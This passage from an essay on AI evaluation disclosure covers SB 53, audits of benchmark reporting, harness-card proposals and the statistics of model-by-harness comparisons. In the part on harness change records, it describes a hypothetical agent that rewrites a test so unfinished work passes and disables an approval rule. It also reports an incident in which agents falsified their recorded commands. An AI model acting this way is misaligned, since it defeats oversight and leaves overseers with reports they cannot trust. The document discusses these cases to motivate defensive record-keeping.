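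The Attorney General does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53. The best-known accusation concerns safeguards rather than benchmark scores. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, which called for special safeguards under its framework. According to the news aggregator AllMind, OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the safeguards weren't needed because the model lacked long-range autonomy.

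That reply depends on a claim about capability. If a developer can skip a safeguard because a model lacks some skill, that decision is only as reliable as the testing for the skill. The dispute illustrates how a weakly elicited result could matter under SB 53 even if nobody published it as a benchmark score, though the public accounts don't establish that OpenAI tested autonomy poorly.

Federal law could still displace the Californian rule, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. As of late November, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast. None of these is a statute. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Pao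 and colleagues note that it prohibits materially false or misleading statements in developers' confidential reports to the regulator. A developer could then face a penalty for overstating the results of a weak danger test, even if the public never saw them.

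## What disclosure would separate a model from its harness

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, a May 2026 audit, began when Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to decide which of two published SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. The scores were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still weren't sure. One report had used the official harness and the other a custom one, and the official harness's version label had changed in the meantime.

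### What papers and model reports disclose

The audit covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older tests without agents, such as MMLU. One auditor read each paper and its public code, and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields. The table shows the averages.

| Field | What it covers | Agent papers | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, task list, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
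| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what its runs cost. None fully specified its harness either, because none gave a digest of the software environment. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the files, so it changes if anything in them changes. Several papers instead gave a tag, a label that maintainers can move to a newer version without telling anyone.

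In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, including the harness field slightly raises the agent papers' average, from 0.36 to 0.38, though they think it lowers the average because the older tests don't have one. The gap between the agent papers and the older tests comes mainly from cost and benchmark identity.

The cost scores are also unreliable. The paper for MBPP, an older coding test, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got zero even though it reported training time for one of its models. The audit is a pilot with one auditor, and it covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not the launch posts where most people see scores.

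Every zero in the audit came from an omission, and the auditor found no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the harness write the record automatically at the end of each run. They doubt that stricter peer review would catch details that nobody wrote down.

Developers' own reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared each chemical or biological benchmark in the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report gave full details of its elicitation.

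A short description of a test can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. On a harder version that the test's makers later recommended, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

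Those reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, but launches in 2026 still left a lot out. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to the announcement of GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark. OpenAI didn't describe the tasks or how it had vetted them, and it compared the model only with its own GPT-5.4.

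### What the main proposals would reveal

Many developers publish model cards, a format introduced in 2019. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original format doesn't specify how to link each result to its benchmark, prompt and scoring settings. Several newer proposals do, and they differ in what a reader could learn from them.

The Harness Card, which Zhang and colleagues propose for every agent benchmark submission, describes the harness in seven layers.

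| Layer | Some of the minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Execution | Isolation, network access, time limits, maximum steps |
| Tool | List of tools, how the harness describes them, format of error messages |
| Context | Length limit, summarising, retrieval, lasting memory |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, stopping rule, delegation |
| Observability | Logs, checkpoints, whether outsiders can audit failures afterwards |
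| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests run before submission |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, points where a person must approve |

A reader could compare two cards to find the layers in which the setups differ. A card for OpenCode, for instance, might have alerted readers to the rule about long replies that probably lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 8 or 9 points. But the minimum fields don't include the wording of the system prompt, the number of attempts behind the score or the time spent on tuning. xAI could have completed a card for Grok 3 without mentioning the vote over 64 answers.

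In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a portable specification that covers similar ground in eight components. It includes the standing instructions that the Harness Card omits. It also separates the sandbox, which limits what an agent can technically reach, from the permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking.

The specification's main addition is a record of how the harness changes. Some agents can now edit their own tools and instructions. Gertler and colleagues imagine one that rewrites a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to change files, and then turns off the approval rule for that tool. A description written when the harness was released would include none of these changes. The specification therefore calls for five records: the harness as shipped, the parts that may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any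 important changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. Judging by its documentation, Claude Code doesn't yet produce the last three in the required form.

An agent that can edit its harness may also be able to edit the record. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations. Agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were partly false, though only in minor ways. The specification calls for storage that the agent can't write to and independent checks that the record matches the real configuration.

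*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but most of it would apply to other tests too. At a minimum, a report must list the elicitation methods for each test, including the prompts, tools and harness, and state which safeguards were active. For full credit, it must also describe how the developer designed the prompts, with examples if possible, and give the sampling settings and the limits on tokens or time. Developers should publish results under other test conditions or state that they didn't try any.

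STREAM also comes closest of the proposals to measuring tuning effort. Its rules call for time figures only for attempts to get around safeguards, but its sample text describes six researchers who worked on elicitation for eight weeks and outside specialists who spent another 120 hours on adversarial prompts. A reader could use such figures to judge whether a model's failure on a test of dangerous capabilities means much.

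Ganhotra proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard, covering the benchmark more than the harness. It would include the results of any review of the tasks, requirements that the tests check but the task descriptions don't mention, precautions against leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

SWE-bench Pro shows why such a trail would help. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Yet scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to Ganhotra. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 percentage points, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The models may have remembered unstated details from training, developers may have tuned their harnesses to supply them,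 or some faults may make tasks easier. Separate scores on the sound and broken tasks would help narrow down the explanations, but OpenAI did not publish which tasks it judged to be broken.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for combining evaluation records, warns that its completeness scores measure how fully an evaluation is reported, not how thorough it was. A developer could test for a dangerous skill with one attempt and a plain prompt, describe this fully, and still get the highest score for disclosure.

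### What the EU and NIST require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires state-of-the-art elicitation, but only from companies that choose to sign it and only in tests for the most serious risks. Signatories' elicitation effort should at least match what realistic misusers could manage, and the tools and harness should match the model's expected use. Signatories report on their tests to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

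The Code is therefore mainly a rule about testing dangerous models properly and reporting confidentially to a regulator. It does little to help a customer compare two coding scores. The EU's AI Act has separate documentation duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including technical documentation and automatic logs. Gertler and colleagues found that neither these duties nor the other AI laws they reviewed prescribe a common record of the harness.

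NIST, the American standards agency, publishes guidance on evaluating AI, including on benchmarks, but cannot require developers to follow it.

In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one developer commits to testing with the best available harnesses and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Outsiders can check the harness commitment only if the developer's reports describe the harnesses it used.

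### Locked harnesses and paired scores

Once a harness is public, anyone can run other models in it. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran the current generation of models in its own small harness. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed these results because they didn't come from the models' developers, and linked to the prompts. This locked-harness comparison ranks the models fairly for anyone who plans to use that harness.

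Disclosure should include the harness's version number even if the harness is locked, since Epoch AI changed its own substantially that same month. It should also list the tasks used, since Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and OpenAI ran 477 for o3.

A developer can also publish two scores, one from a common public harness and one from its own, as ARC Prize now does for its puzzle games. The difference is how many points the developer's harness adds to its model's score. Readers who suspect that every company tunes would then have a figure for each one instead of having to guess the average.

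Measuring how a rival's model would do in the same proprietary harness requires a factorial comparison, because paired scores don't show this. According to Zhang and colleagues, the smallest useful comparison has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, task order, test environment, model settings and stopping rules in all four combinations.

### Two models in each other's harnesses

Suppose one developer reports 70% for model M₁ in its harness H₁, and another reports 66% for M₂ in H₂. An outside tester then runs each model in the other developer's harness. The table gives two sets of invented results, both consistent with the published scores.

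| Model | Case 1, H₁ | Case 1, H₂ | Case 2, H₁ | Case 2, H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 70 | 67 | 70 | 58 |
| M₂ | 69 | 66 | 60 | 66 |

The model effect is the difference between the two models' average scores. In case 2, it is

(70 + 58)/2 − (60 + 66)/2 = 64 − 63 = 1 point.

The harness effect is the difference between the two harnesses' averages:

(70 + 60)/2 − (58 + 66)/2 = 65 − 62 = 3 points.

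The interaction is the amount by which M₁'s lead changes from one harness to the other:

(70 − 60) − (58 − 66) = 10 − (−8) = 18 points.

Case 1 has the same model effect (1 point) and harness effect (3 points), but no interaction. M₁ leads by one point in either harness, so it makes sense to call it the slightly better model.

In case 2, M₁ leads by 10 points in one harness and trails by 8 in the other. The average lead of 1 point describes neither, and it depends on giving the harnesses equal weight. If a share w of a customer's work runs in H₁, the expected lead of M₁ is

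10w − 8(1 − w) = 18w − 8.

M₁ is the better choice for this customer if more than 44% of the work runs in H₁, and M₂ is better otherwise. Adding a third harness to the test could change the average again. M₁ has no single score independent of the harness, since it scores 70 in one and 58 in the other.

The interaction can't be detected from the published scores. Their 4-point difference is the model effect plus the harness effect, and the interaction cancels out because both models gain equally from running in their own harness. The same is true of any two-by-two grid, so if two developers each report only their own model in their own harness, readers can't detect even a large interaction.

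An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four scores. On 500 tasks, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and an interaction would have one of about 4.3 points if the four runs were independent. An 18-point interaction would then be clearly distinguishable from noise. With only 100 tasks, the interaction's standard error would be about 9.5 points, so 18 points would be just under two standard errors and could still be due to chance. Using the same tasks in every combination usually reduces the noise, because a task that is hard for one combination tends to be hard for the others.

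Zhang and colleagues also recommend repeated runs and a standard measure of the interaction's size relative to the noise, partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

SS stands for a sum of squared deviations. In case 2, the interaction moves each score 4.5 points above or below the value expected from the two average effects. With two runs of each combination, the interaction's sum of squares is 8 × 4.5² = 162. If the two runs fall 3 points above and below their average, the error sum of squares is 8 × 3² = 72, and η²ₚ is 162/(162 + 72), or about 0.69.

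This measure tends to be too high in small grids, and a large value doesn't necessarily mean the ranking changes. If M₁ scored 10 points more in both harnesses, η²ₚ would still be 0.69, but M₁ would lead in both. Zhang and colleagues therefore want testers to report the number of ranking changes too.

### Score against tuning effort

A two-by-two test doesn't account for tuning effort, although one company may have spent months on its harness and the other a few days. A plot of score against tuning effort can show how much of a lead came from that work. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues similarly argued in *Show Your Work* that machine learning researchers should report the expected best result as a function of how many settings they had tried, because the ranking of two methods can depend on that number.

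If V is the score of a randomly chosen configuration, the best of n independent choices is no higher than v with probability

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

Suppose a developer's model scores 60% in half of the configurations the developer might try, 65% in three-tenths of them, and 70% in the remaining fifth. A rival model scores 66% in every configuration. Assume these scores are accurate and come from held-out questions, so that chance doesn't affect them.

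| Configurations tried | Expected best score, tunable model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 66% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 66% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 66% |
| 5 | 68.2% | 66% |
| 10 | 69.5% | 66% |

The tunable model trails its rival with little tuning and leads after three attempts. Both rankings are correct, but a developer who reports only the result after ten attempts hides that a customer with less time might do better with the rival.

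Engineers learn from failures as they tune, so their attempts aren't random draws. A developer could instead record the best held-out score after each week of work and the hours spent. This would take little extra work because developers have to measure progress anyway. In a test for a dangerous skill, the record would also show whether the score was still rising when the tuning stopped.

The sample results in STREAM are a rough version of such a curve. An invented model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with both the better harness and a larger budget. The last step also switches from the average of five runs to the best of five, so the reader can't tell how much the budget added. Changing one thing at a time is more informative.

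### Objections to disclosure

Companies may regard their harnesses as trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues accept that a public description need not include source code or private prompts, as long as the developer keeps them and publishes a hash of each, a fingerprint like the digest described earlier. An authorised tester who later sees the prompt can use the hash to confirm that it is the one used to produce the score. The developer can still state publicly whether the prompt contains advice written for that benchmark, and can publish a score from a common harness without revealing anything about its own. Confidential access resolves most of the concern about trade secrets, although other researchers still can't repeat the secret run.

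A tester with access only to the developer's records can verify what the developer did, but finding out whether a stronger harness would raise the score requires running the model. A developer that relies on confidential checks should say which kind of access it gave. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites minimum conditions for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025.

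Publishing some prompts would do harm because they would help people get around safeguards or carry out an attack. Held-out questions don't solve this problem because the prompt itself is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The developer can still publish the general type of method and the hours spent. This works well if the outside body has the expertise and freedom to criticise the work.

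Opaque features of a company's interface are harder to disclose, because the tester may not have the relevant information. ARC Prize, for example, can't see the private reasoning that GPT-6 Astra carries from move to move. Publishing the harness code doesn't reveal what the company's servers do. The tester can compare scores with the feature on and off, which measures its effect but doesn't explain it. To learn more, the tester would need confidential access to the company's internal logs. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of each run.

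The objection about cost applies more to extra tests than to disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi made two open-source agent tools save a record after every run by adding about 30 lines of code to each. A factorial comparison, which tests every model in every harness, can also be cheap. Zhang and colleagues report spending $216 to test three models in three harnesses, of which about $91 went to testing GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in the simplest and fullest harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, the cheapest GPT-6 Astra run cost $17,332, so four such runs would cost nearly $70,000. For tests that expensive, it would be reasonable to require a factorial comparison only when a developer claims to beat a rival, or to use a random subset of tasks and report the wider margin of error.

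A developer can disclose everything and still choose the harness that most favors its model. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Held-out questions remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck or from fitting the harness to particular test questions, but not the part that comes from a real interaction between model and harness. In case 2 above, M₁ would keep its 10-point lead in H₁ on any number of new questions, so its developer would have every reason to test it there. A better remedy is to have someone else choose the harness in advance.

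In a test for a dangerous skill, a developer can make its model look safer by using a weak harness. Held-out questions don't help detect this, because a model in a weak harness will score just as badly on new questions as on old ones. Publishing the harness helps experts notice the weakness, as it did when Google's researchers retested Meta's benchmark. But they may notice only after the model's release, so outside testers need access to the model before then and permission to use their own harness.

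### A minimum list of fields

None of the proposals covers everything that the disputes over launch scores turned on. A short list that combines them would contain:

- the exact model version, the date of the run, and any safeguards that were active;
- the benchmark version, the number of tasks, which tasks the developer left out, and the version of the grader;
- the name and version of the harness, its tools, its rules for memory and stopping, and the resources of the test machine;
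- the system prompt, or a hash of it with a statement about any advice specific to the benchmark;
- the reasoning effort, the sampling settings, and the limits on steps and tokens;
- the number of attempts per task and the rule for turning them into one score;
- the number of configurations tried and the hours spent on tuning, for the developer's own model and for each rival it tested;
- whether the final questions played any part in the tuning;
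- the cost of the run, the uncertainty in the score, and the number of tasks lost to technical errors;
- a second score from a public harness that other developers also use, or the reason there isn't one;
- the name of any outside body that checked the details the developer withheld, and whether it could run the model itself.
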